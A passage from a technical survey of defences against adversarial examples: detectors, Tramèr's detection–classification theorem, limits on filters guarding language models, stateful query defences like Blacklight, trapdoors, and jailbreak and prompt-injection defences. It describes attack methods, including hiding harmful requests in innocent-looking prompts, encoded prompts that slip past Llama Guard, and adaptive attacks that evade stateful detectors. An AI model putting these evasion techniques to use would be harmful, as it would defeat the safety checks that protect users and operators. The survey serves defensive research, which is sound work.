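Real detectors lose sensitivity as the threshold becomes stricter. When Xu and colleagues reduced feature squeezing's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.9% to 1.28%, to compare it with MagNet, its detection rate fell from 85% to 62%. MagNet caught 50% at the same setting. If 100 of a million inputs were attacks, feature squeezing would then raise about 12,800 false alarms and catch 62 attacks, assuming the attackers ignore the defence. Against attackers who take the defence into account, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch about 22 attacks.

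This is why Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to report how many attacks a detector catches at a 1% false positive rate, as well as its accuracy. A detector that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate on the traffic in this example. Even a 1% false positive rate is too high for many services.

Automatic blocking in the original example would refuse about 105 harmless inputs for every attack it stopped. That makes sense only if a successful attack does more than about 105 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. This might be true at the door of a secure laboratory, where a wrongly refused employee can ring a bell, but probably not on a photo-sharing site. A milder response, such as asking for another photograph, makes each false alarm less harmful, so a higher false-alarm rate is tolerable.

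Human review avoids wrongful refusals but takes time. At 30 seconds per alarm, 10,094 alarms would take one person 84 hours. Reviewers also can't identify attacks by noise that is too faint to see, though for some tasks they don't need to. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a face recognition system could call a person when it detects a possible attack, and that person only has to judge whether the face matches. Review is much less practical when a person can't quickly do the classifier's job, such as deciding whether a program is malicious. Reviewers who see about 105 false alarms for each real one may also stop checking carefully.

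A larger share of alarms are real if the operator can narrow down the traffic first. In the phishing case described by NIST, about 2% of the pages marked as uncertain were adversarial. If 2% of a million inputs were attacks, the detector in the example would raise 19,000 real alarms and 9,800 false ones.

### What a beatable detector is still good for

Defenders reply that a detector can be useful even if it can be beaten, because it can make attacks harder. The adaptive attack on feature squeezing took about 20 seconds per digit, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary version. Grosse and colleagues found that attacks which escaped their extra label needed changes 150% larger, and larger changes are easier for a person to notice.

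Detectors tend to hinder attackers less once someone builds a better attack. For the same extra-label defence, Carlini and Wagner needed changes only 10% larger. The extra computing time matters little to an attacker who needs one success, such as a single malicious program that passes as harmless. That study's strongest evidence that detectors make attacks harder is random dropout on CIFAR-10, which required changes five times as large, although they remained invisible.

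A better argument for detectors is that they can expose careless or unskilled attackers. Some detectors caught most attacks by zero-knowledge attackers, such as those who download a standard attack and run it unchanged. Xu and colleagues point out that a detector can also flag an attacker's failed attempts before one succeeds. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing flagged 22% of failed adversarial examples, compared with 4.9% of normal images. The 22% is only a rough estimate because it comes from a few dozen examples at most.

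If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of raising an alarm, an attacker who failed ten times would have a 92% chance of raising at least one. But a harmless user who sent ten images would have a 40% chance of raising at least one too. An operator that banned users after one alarm would soon lose many customers, so it would have to look at how often a user raises alarms or how similar that user's queries are.

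## Is detecting an adversarial example easier than resisting it?

A hardened classifier has to classify an altered input correctly, while a detector only has to flag it. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that detection, which many researchers have assumed to be much easier, has an advantage of at most a factor of two in the size of the attacker's change, if computing time is unlimited. A detector that withstands changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2. The reverse conversion also works.

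### What counts as a failure

Take an input x with correct label y, and let d be a way of measuring distance, such as L∞ or L2. A classifier f has to answer every time. Its robust risk is the share of inputs on which an attacker can make it fail:

R(f, ε) = Pr[ f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ]

Now let g be a classifier and detector combined, which may answer "reject" instead of giving a label. Rejecting an altered input is a success, but rejecting the original is a failure:

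D(g, ε) = Pr[ g(x) ≠ y, or g gives a wrong label to some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ]

Without the first condition, a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score. In both cases, robust accuracy is one minus the risk.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr builds the classifier f from the detector g. Given an input x̂, f does the following:

1. Run g on x̂. If g gives a label, return it.
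2. If g rejects x̂, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with class A at 0 and class B at 1. The detector accepts only points within 0.1 of either class and gives them that class's label. An attacker who starts at 0 and can move 0.8 cannot reach the points accepted as B, which begin at 0.9, so the detector is robust at 0.8. The derived classifier should then be robust at 0.4. Given an input at 0.4, it searches from 0 to 0.8, finds accepted points only near 0, and outputs A. Given an input at 0.6, it searches from 0.2 to 1 and outputs B.

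No classifier could be robust at 0.5 here, because an attacker can move inputs from either class to the midpoint, which can have only one label. A detector can reject the midpoint. Similarly, when the L∞ limit for handwritten digits is 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square. A classifier can then do no better than chance, but a detector can learn to reject grey squares.

The proof shows that if f gives the wrong label to some x̂ within ε/2 of x, then g fails within ε of x.

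- If g accepted x̂ with the wrong label, g has already failed.
- If the search found an input x′ with the wrong label, then x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so g fails within ε.
- If the search found nothing, g must have rejected x itself, since x is within ε/2 of x̂. Rejecting an unaltered input also counts as a failure.

The derived classifier's robust risk at ε/2 is therefore no higher than the detector's at ε. Its clean accuracy is also at least as good, because it copies every label the detector gives.

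Engineers use the same argument for error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets a string that is neither 000 nor 111 and knows there was an error. The receiver can correct one flip by choosing the nearer of the two, but not two flips, because 000 might arrive as 011, which is nearer to 111. In general, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

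### Turning a classifier into a detector

The reverse construction builds a detector from a classifier. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and rejects x̂ if the classifier gives any input within ε/2 of it a different label. On the line, if the classifier switches from A to B at 0.5 and ε/2 is 0.4, the detector rejects everything between 0.1 and 0.9, as the original detector did.

If the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label, the classifier gives that label to every point within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x and x̂. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust at x.

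The detector has lower clean accuracy than the classifier. An ordinary member of class A at 0.3 is on the correct side of the classifier's boundary, but the detector rejects it for being too close. In general, the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 model has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. If the second figure is exact, the derived detector would withstand changes of up to 16/255 on about 74% of images. But it would also reject about 20% of all unaltered images despite the classifier labelling them correctly, which would be too many for most services.

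Certified models make this construction practical, since a system can reject any input whose label it cannot prove stable. It will also reject some stable inputs, because proofs can fail. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a certified detector for existing classifiers and reports that it works better when developers have hardened the classifier with adversarial training or random noise. One would expect this if detecting adversarial examples and resisting them are closely related tasks.

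### A check on fourteen detectors

The theorem gives reviewers a quick way to test a detector's published results. They can work out what robust accuracy the results imply for a classifier at half the distance, and compare that with the best classifier anyone has built. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated the detector's robust accuracy as

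100% − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − error rate on clean inputs

One CIFAR-10 detector, by Raghuram and others, had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and mislabelled 5% of clean images. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives 56%. This formula is pessimistic because it may count the same image twice.

The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. The table shows six of the 14, including one of the two exceptions.

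| Detector | Test set | Size limit ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | Digits | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu) | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

None of the 12 papers said that its detector implied a breakthrough in classification. More likely, the tests were too weak. Most of the inventors had not tested their detectors against adaptive attacks, and Carlini, Wagner, Tramèr and others have since broken several of the 14.

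Even an adaptive test can fail this check. Raghuram's detector also had impressive results on handwritten digits under adaptive attacks with an L2 limit of 8.9, which is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit. Within that limit, an attacker could replace a picture of one digit with a real picture of another, and no detector could flag the replacement without also flagging normal inputs.

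The derived classifier may take an astronomically long time to run, so the 12 results could be right even though they imply a classifier that beats practical ones. Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by letting it run longer. The derived classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and data seems to be what limits robustness. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, yet it does much worse on new ones. This is evidence about current methods, and Tramèr doesn't present it as a proof that the 12 results are wrong.

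The comparison also needs updating because classifiers have improved since 2022. Narrow gaps such as Grosse's 98% against 94% might close today, but gaps as wide as Miller's 75% against 30% are less likely to.

The formula gives a believable result for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier. The verifier misses 57.2% of attacks at 8/255 and has a 5.5% false positive rate, which leaves an implied robust accuracy of at most about 37%. The best classifiers of 2022 had already reached 79% at 4/255. This removes one reason to doubt the verifier but doesn't show that it works.

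Weak testing can't inflate the scores of certified defences, and results for certified classifiers and detectors match closely when the detector's perturbation limit is twice the classifier's. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both limits doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255. Tramèr cautions that extra computing time plausibly helps with certification, so the theorem predicts less here.

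### What the theorem leaves open

The second step of the construction searches every input near x̂, and nobody knows how to do that reliably in a reasonable time for a deep network. The theorem therefore doesn't give developers a practical way to turn a detector into a usable classifier, and it doesn't rule out that detection is easier for a system that has to answer within a second. Tramèr thinks an efficient version is unlikely, at least with this approach.

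Some known limits on robust classifiers also apply to detectors. In the toy problem of Tsipras et al., where a robust model has to give up clean accuracy, a detector faces the same trade-off when the changes to the input are twice as large. Proofs that only show robust classifiers are slow to find do not apply to detectors, because the classifier derived from a detector is allowed to be slow.

The theorem also does not apply to stickers, because its proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and the usual measure of a sticker's size does not. Suppose the size of a change is the number of pixels in the smallest single patch that covers it. Adding a small sticker to one corner of an image is a small change, and so is adding another to the opposite corner. But the smallest patch that covers both is nearly the whole image, so the combined change is far larger than the sum of the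 two.

The theorem covers only the worst-case change to a single input, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that detectors can catch attackers who are unaware of them. It also doesn't apply to systems that compare a query with the same user's earlier ones, because those systems use information that a single input doesn't contain.

### When there is more than one right answer

A classifier has one right answer for each input, but a chatbot may have thousands. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) studied whether this difference changes the relation between detecting an attack and answering correctly despite it, which they call mitigation. Randomised smoothing is one example of mitigation.

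The setting is a game with three moves. The developer trains a model and gives it to the attacker. The attacker sends back a batch of inputs, with no limit on how far they differ from normal ones. The defender then responds. A detecting defender wins if it flags the batch or if the original model's answers were good enough. A mitigating defender may substitute its own answers, and wins if those are good enough or if it flags the batch. Both kinds of defender must let ordinary batches through unflagged almost every time. The attacker and defender can use far fewer data samples than the developer used for training.

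For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A mitigating defender can be used to detect attacks by comparing its answers on a batch of inputs with the original model's. If they differ much, the original model is probably wrong, so the batch is flagged. The other direction is almost trivial, because a mitigating defender is also allowed to flag attacks. This equivalence is efficient and needs no limit on the size of the change to the input, but it is weaker than Tramèr's in that it doesn't produce a classifier that always answers.

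A detecting defence of this kind exists for simple models. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, describes one that Goldwasser and others devised in 2020. Given a new input, the system looks for two models that agree on all the training data but disagree on that input, and abstains if it finds them. If it finds none, its answer must be correct, provided that some model of the permitted kind is perfectly accurate. With a limited family of models, the system will rarely abstain on normal inputs, but deep networks are so flexible that it could probably find such a pair for almost any input.

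Comparing two models' answers doesn't work for tasks with many valid answers, since two good models will usually write different replies. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task in which mitigation is possible and detection is not. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to one input is also a somewhat harder input. The attacker feeds the model its own answers until one is too hard for the model, then sends that input in encrypted form. Half of all normal inputs are encrypted too, so a detector can't tell that this one is too hard.

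A mitigating defender doesn't need to tell whether an input is adversarial. It secretly trains a slightly better model on fresh data and uses that model to answer every query. If the original model used K samples, the defender needs only about √K more, or about 100 more if K is 10,000. The attacker can't produce inputs much harder than the original model could, and the better model can handle those. Mitigation works here because the attack fails to transfer to a model with slightly more training.

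The proof assumes an honest developer and three cryptographic tools: encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal only that a statement is true, and unforgeable signatures. The task is artificial, but the theorem requires only one such task. So an attack that is proved undetectable may still be stoppable. It is not known whether any attack on a real chatbot behaves like the one in this task.

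### Can a small filter guard a large language model?

Many chatbot services put a smaller model in front of the main one to reject harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, proved a limit on such filters, using a time-lock puzzle. This is a message that anyone can open, but only after a long computation. The classic version asks for

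r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two primes that multiply to n and can take a shortcut. With r = 2, n = 55 and t = 10, a solver has to square ten times to reach 16. The maker, who knows that 55 = 5 × 11, can reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 24. With an n of hundreds of digits and an enormous t, the solver may need hours for something that takes the maker a moment. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that nobody can speed up the squaring by using more processors.

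In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle, so that the request looks like random digits. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to make its choices, and the attacker replaces those numbers with the locked request. The result reads like any other innocent prompt. A model built for the purpose can recover the locked request from the text, solve the puzzle and obey the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

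The theorem's main limitation is that it relies on a purpose-built model. It shows that, for any ordinary model, someone could construct a malicious variant that a weak filter cannot guard. As Marinov and Fitzgerald explain, it does not show that the ordinary model is vulnerable. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) missed this distinction and concluded that there will always be a way through any filter-based system. Ball and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that a regulator may have to filter a company's model without seeing inside it, and so needs a filter that works for every possible model. That is a good reason for a regulator to care about the theorem, but it matters less to a developer filtering prompts for a model it trained itself.

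The theorem also requires the filter to be much weaker than the model. If the model can take t steps in sequence, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than t^c, for some constant c between 0 and 1 that depends on the puzzle. If c were 0.5 and the model could take a million steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take fewer than a thousand. Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources used for safety must match or exceed those used for capability, which goes further than this theorem. They point out that guard models have far fewer parameters than the models they protect, but the theorem compares sequential steps rather than parameter counts.

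An earlier version of the same work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), also covers stronger filters, but only when the model actively helps the attacker by sharing a secret key with them or publishing a key of its own.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit on filters that read the model's reply. It holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but only for harm that is very hard to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. They acknowledge that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the result does not rule out blocking a plainly dangerous recipe. Filters that rewrite prompts are also limited, but the proof covers only edits that a hidden watermark could survive. No known watermark survives every edit, so a filter that thoroughly rephrases each prompt may fall outside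 the proof.

To test whether the theory matters in practice, Ball and colleagues tried 1,097 known attack prompts on two small filters from 2024. Meta's Llama Guard let through 34% of them and Google's ShieldGemma 79%. With the prompts encoded in simple ways, Llama Guard let through 66% to 88%, depending on the encoding, and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%. The filters' weakness here is different from the one in the theorem. Jaiden Fairoze, who led the study that inspired this test, told Quanta Magazine, "We didn't really use any actual cryptography." A better filter could decode these prompts or refuse text that looks encoded, whereas the theorem's prompts look normal.

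Recent papers build on these results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates them in a general framework for AI security, and *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) attributes many successful attacks on chatbots to the gap between a fast filter and a slower, more capable model.

The proofs about filtering all concern filters outside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) instead looks for signs of harm in the model's internal states, which such filters can't access. Ball and colleagues also recommend that auditors get access to a model's internals. A defence with this access falls outside the theorem's assumptions but can still fail, since adaptive attacks have beaten image detectors that read a classifier's activations.

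## What does responding to the attacker add?

An attacker without direct access to a service's model has to send it queries, and the operator sees every one. Tramèr's theorem doesn't limit a detector that compares those queries. If the detector flags an attack in progress, the operator can respond before the attack succeeds.

The mildest response is to reject the suspicious query. An honest user whose query is flagged by mistake loses one answer, but a refusal shows an attacker that their query was detected. The service can instead return a misleading answer, such as the second most likely label, so that the attacker unknowingly searches in the wrong direction.

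Other responses target the account. Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute in 2019, and at that rate an attack that needs 14,720 queries takes about eight minutes. If the operator slows a suspicious account to one query a minute, the same attack takes ten days. A ban stops the attack at once, unless the attacker can open another account.

The operator can also ask a person to examine the whole series of queries, or update the defence, for instance by retraining the model on the attacker's images. As Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out, operators usually freeze a model once they have tested it. Retraining will therefore rarely be quick enough to stop the attack that prompted it.

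### Why black-box attacks need many queries

A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient, so they have to estimate it by changing the image slightly and observing how the model's output changes. Testing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values separately would take 3,072 queries for a single step. Practical attacks use fewer queries by testing random combinations of changes, or by following the boundary where the label changes.

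Black-box attacks still need a lot of queries. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran five of them on an undefended CIFAR-10 model, and the median number of queries ranged from 760 to 6,447, depending on the attack. Most of these queries were slight variations on one image. In their ImageNet tests, consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than two random photographs.

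Each query may look harmless, since most don't fool the model, but the series is unusual. Similarly, a system may lock an account after repeated wrong passwords, even though a single wrong password isn't suspicious.

### Comparing each user's queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first defence against adversarial examples that uses a user's query history. For each new image, the system does the following:

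1. Convert the image into a list of 256 numbers with a network that gives similar images similar lists, even if one is a rotated or brightened copy of the other.
2. Find the 50 most similar images among the user's recent queries.
3. Compute the average distance to those 50, and flag the query if it is below a threshold.
4. Cancel the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which one gave the attack away.

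They set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of the ordinary training images if someone sent them in random order.

Both standard attacks tested against the system eventually succeeded every time. But one of them needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, so the attacker would have used up 288 accounts to make one adversarial example. The other needed 325,200 queries and 6,377 accounts. In both cases the system caught the attacker about once every 51 queries, which is almost as early as it could, because it needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything.

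How much account bans cost the attacker depends on the price of an account. Suppose an attack needs 10,000 queries and the service bans each account after 50. The attacker then needs 10,000 / 50 = 200 accounts. If each account requires a $2 phone number, the accounts cost $400. If a script can open them for free, the ban is only a nuisance. A more efficient attack that needs 1,000 queries would use only 20 accounts.

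Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that disguised their queries. The most effective succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. At Google's 2019 prices, its queries would have cost about $20. Avoiding detection on a single account would have raised the cost to about $1,500 if the service stored the last 10,000 queries. If it instead stored the last 100 hours of queries, the attack would have taken more than a year, because the attacker would have had to keep waiting for old queries to expire.

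These estimates assume that accounts are scarce. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that switching accounts costs almost nothing, which is probably more realistic for a free service. A detector that examines each account separately can also miss an attack spread over many accounts.

### Comparing queries across all users

Blacklight, built by Li and colleagues, compares each query with recent queries from all users. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes most faint noise. For a CIFAR-10 image, it then hashes each of the 3,053 runs of 20 neighbouring values, turning each run into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Blacklight also mixes in a secret random value so that attackers can't compute the codes themselves. It keeps 50 of the codes as the image's fingerprint and flags a query if more than 25 match the fingerprint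 of any earlier image.

Fingerprints make the comparison fast. Comparing one ImageNet photograph directly with a million others took 23 minutes on a server, while Blacklight can search 100,000 stored fingerprints in a few milliseconds. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes.

Blacklight rejects each query it flags but doesn't ban accounts. This works only if it catches nearly all of the attack's queries, because the attacker can continue from another account using the answers to any unflagged queries. Against most of the five attacks, it caught over 95% of queries, usually catching the first within seven queries. It caught only 62% to 69% of one slow attack's queries on three of the four image tasks, but no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries on any task.

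On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' earlier system flagged less than 2% of attack queries, and attackers who continued after each detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to that system, because it clears a user's history after each detection and relies on the ban to stop the attack.

Blacklight also has to clear its records periodically. If it cleared them daily, an attacker who stopped at each rejection and resumed after the next reset would need about three years to complete the fastest of the five attacks.

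Later adaptive attacks got past Blacklight much more quickly. *Query Provenance Analysis* tested an attack called OARS, which succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against a similar system. OARS exploits the information in these systems' rejections, which is a serious weakness of rejecting queries openly.

*Query Provenance Analysis* also presents a defence that links each query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the structure of the whole series. An attack's queries tend to form a branching tree, because the attacker tries many variations of an image, moves to a better one and repeats, while ordinary queries are mostly unrelated. The defence reduced the success rate of OARS to 4.08%, with a false positive rate of 0.04%.

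Stateful defences must trade off missed attacks against false alarms. If a system flags only near-copies of earlier queries, an attacker can space the queries further apart. Flagging looser resemblances catches more honest users. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of these systems. They note that developers usually choose the similarity measure and threshold by hand, based on what works in tests.

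### Attackers and defenders that learn

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through trial and reward, to train both the attacker and the defender. The attacker sees only labels and learns which settings and disguises work best. The defender sees only the content of the queries, not account names or addresses. It learns how similar a new query must be to the last suspected attack query to count as part of the attack. For queries that meet this threshold, it returns the second most likely label instead of rejecting them, so the attacker doesn't learn that anything is wrong.

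The experiment consisted of 100 attacks on a CIFAR-10 model, each using up to 5,000 queries. There were two types of attack: BAGS, which searches at random, and HSJA, which estimates the direction of the decision boundary. The table shows how often each type succeeded against a model without adversarial training.

| Attacker | Defender | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5% | 100% |
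| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Fixed rule | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed rule | 93% | 85% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Learning | Learning, best result for the attacker | 5% | 23% |
| Learning | Learning, best result for the defender | 0% | 1% |

The fixed rule appeared to work very well until the attacker adapted to it. The learning attacker also beat Blacklight 98% of the time with BAGS and 78% with HSJA, even though it received no rejections to learn from. Misleading the attacker therefore removes one source of information, but a determined attacker can still make progress.

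From these results and a mathematical analysis, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that active defences are necessary against such attacks but not sufficient. HSJA can find an adversarial example if the model always returns its actual prediction. To prevent this, the system must sometimes respond differently to the same image, depending on whether that image is part of an attack. But if the policy for doing so is fixed, the attacker can learn it.

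"Necessary" is accurate for today's hardened models, which still have many adversarial examples inside the size limit, but it is a little too strong as a general claim. A model with no such examples could answer every query truthfully without helping the attacker.

The experiment also makes hardening look weaker than it is. HSJA succeeded 100% of the time against an adversarially trained model too, but an attack counted as successful at any L2 distance up to 3, six times the usual limit. After 5,000 queries, HSJA's average change was 0.75 on the hardened model and 0.41 on the ordinary one, so hardening nearly doubled the change the attacker needed.

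### Trapdoors

Some active defences set a trap for the attacker. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) applied the honeypot idea to the model itself in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. The developer trains a deliberate weakness, called a trapdoor, into the model, so that a certain pattern pushes any image towards a chosen label. An algorithm searching for an easy way to change the label tends to find the trapdoor, and the resulting image produces internal activations that the defender can recognise.

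A trapdoor can expose an attacker who sends only one query, even if the attacker prepared the image on a stolen copy of the model. It doesn't help if the attack uses one of the model's natural weaknesses instead. An attacker who knows about the trapdoors can also try to avoid them.

### Is a misleading score an active defence?

Attackers who can see a model's scores often track the margin, the original label's score minus the highest other score. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) distorts this margin while leaving the predicted label unchanged.

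Their defence divides the possible margins into many narrow bands and alternates between two formulas. With their default settings, a true margin m between 0 and 6 becomes 1.8 + 0.7m in half of the bands and 1.8 − 0.3m in the others. Suppose an attacker has reduced the true margin to 3.05, which the service reports as about 0.89. The next change reduces it to 2.95, but this falls in a band that uses the other formula, so the service reports about 3.87. An attacker who keeps only changes that lower the reported margin will discard this one. Every true margin between 0 and 3.05 produces a higher reported value than 3.05 does, so this attacker can make no further progress unless a single change flips the label.

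Fu and colleagues tested Dashed Line Defense on three ImageNet networks, using four versions of one attack with 2,500 queries each. Some versions were meant to cope with distorted scores. Under whichever version did the most damage, the networks had between 60.9% and 81.4% accuracy on images they had originally classified correctly, compared with between 1.6% and 15.1% without the defence. With an earlier defence of the same kind, one of the networks had 73.4% accuracy under the standard attack, but only 22.2% under an adapted one. Fu and colleagues chose the versions used against their own defence, so an outsider may find a more effective attack.

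Dashed Line Defense misleads attackers by distorting the scores they receive, but it is passive in the sense used here because it applies the same fixed rule to every query without trying to detect an attack. It would become part of an active defence if the operator distorted scores only for suspicious accounts. It has no effect on attackers who use only the labels, and it also distorts the scores that honest users rely on.

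### Do these methods need attack samples?

Stateful detection and trapdoors are active, and most versions are attack-agnostic. The developer of a stateful detector assumes that an attacker will send many similar queries, but doesn't need a recording of any attack. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained their similarity network on ordinary images and altered copies of them, and set the threshold using ordinary images. Dashed Line Defense is passive, and it is also attack-agnostic because it needs no attack samples.

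The learning defender is attack-specific because it trains by playing against attacks. Its skill only partly carried over to new attacks. Defenders trained against other attackers faced OARS versions of BAGS and HSJA on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model. The BAGS version never succeeded, but the HSJA version succeeded half the time. After the defender retrained against OARS, the HSJA version succeeded only 5% of the time.

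### When honest users look like attackers

Li and colleagues reported a false positive rate below 0.1% for Blacklight on standard test images, which were largely unrelated to one another. Real users often send similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tested Blacklight on 100 harmless sequences, each with 50 frames from camera footage. Blacklight flagged all 100 with its recommended settings for CIFAR-10 and 96 with those for ImageNet. Adjusting the settings stopped these false alarms, but Blacklight then caught only 53 and 41 of 100 attacks.

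Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a second check. When their system finds a group of similar queries, it examines how the model's confidence changes from one query to the next. In an attack, each query depends on earlier replies, so the confidence tends to shift steadily, whereas the camera stills showed no such trend. The system caught all 100 attacks and flagged none of 300 harmless series in each of the two settings. But they had used camera stills to tune the system, so it may still flag other kinds of honest use. A camera filming nightfall, for example, might produce a steady trend.

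The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. With open rejection, the user knows that something went wrong and can try another picture or complain. A ban is harsher. Even if each harmless query had only a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, a customer who sent 1,000 queries would have a 63% chance of raising at least one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate.

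Misleading answers can do the most damage because an honest user has no reason to question them. In tests by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, the learning defence lowered accuracy on harmless images by at most 0.53 percentage points, but those images were unrelated to one another. A clinic that sends successive scans of one patient might look much more like an attacker, and a false label could affect the patient's treatment. For such a service, open rejection is safer, even though it gives an attacker more information.

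### Attacks that need few or no queries

Watching queries doesn't help against an attack that someone prepares on another model and sends only once. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with adversarial training on examples made against several other models. In their test, this cut the success rate of one transferred attack from 73.8% to 14.4%. But the model's error rate on clean images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%, which would be too high for many services.

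An attacker who will accept any wrong answer on any image doesn't need to run a search. The CIFAR-10 model that Chen and colleagues defended was 92% accurate, so the attacker would find a mistake after trying about 13 ordinary images on average.

If the developer has released the model's weights, or someone has stolen them, the attacker can test millions of changes to an input on their own computer. The operator doesn't see those tests, so it can't respond by slowing down or banning the attacker.

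A printed sticker has the same advantage. The attacker can perfect it in advance on a similar model and put it on a road sign, where it may fool a passing car the first time the car's camera captures it. The car has no earlier queries to compare it with, and banning an account afterwards would not protect the passengers.

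## Which kinds of defence protect large language models?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to break its developer's rules, for instance by explaining how to make a chemical weapon. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads while doing a task for someone else. For example, a seller might put one on a web page so that AI shopping assistants choose that seller's product. Both are adversarial examples, but neither has a natural ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input.

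For images, a limit of 8/255 per pixel usually ensures that a picture of a cat still shows a cat. A jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to any original prompt. The attacker can translate a forbidden request, wrap it in a story or spread it over ten messages, as long as its purpose stays the same. Counting changed words can't replace the pixel limit, because a translation changes every word but keeps the meaning, and a single changed word can make a harmless question dangerous. Certificates therefore cover only narrow kinds of change. Erase-and-check, for example, deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains, but its guarantee holds only if the attacker has added no more than a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful prompt.

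An attack's success is also harder to define. An image classifier's label is right or wrong, but whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, which testers usually leave to another language model. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 272 studies in *SoK* and ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models. The measured success rate could change with the information the automated judge received, even when the outputs were identical, and a low rate sometimes meant only that the model had failed to carry out the disguised task. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Some defences also made models worse at harmless tasks, and some turned a safe answer into a harmful one.

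### Placing the main defences

Refusal training is the defence most similar to adversarial training. The developer collects harmful requests, including known jailbreaks, and trains the model to decline them. This is a passive defence, even though the model judges each request, because declining is the correct output for a forbidden request, as "cat" is for a picture of a cat. It is attack-specific to the extent that it uses known jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-5 that training focused on refusals can be brittle when users hide their intent. It moved to "safe completions", which aim to give as much help as is safe, such as a general explanation without the dangerous details.

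Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and others proposed in 2024, act on the model's internal activations. The developer trains the model so that the activations that normally accompany harmful text no longer lead to it, while the activations for harmless text stay the same. A model that starts on a forbidden answer should then break off or produce nonsense. This training needs examples of harmful text but not of jailbreaks, so the defence is passive and attack-agnostic. It relies on different jailbreaks producing similar activations.

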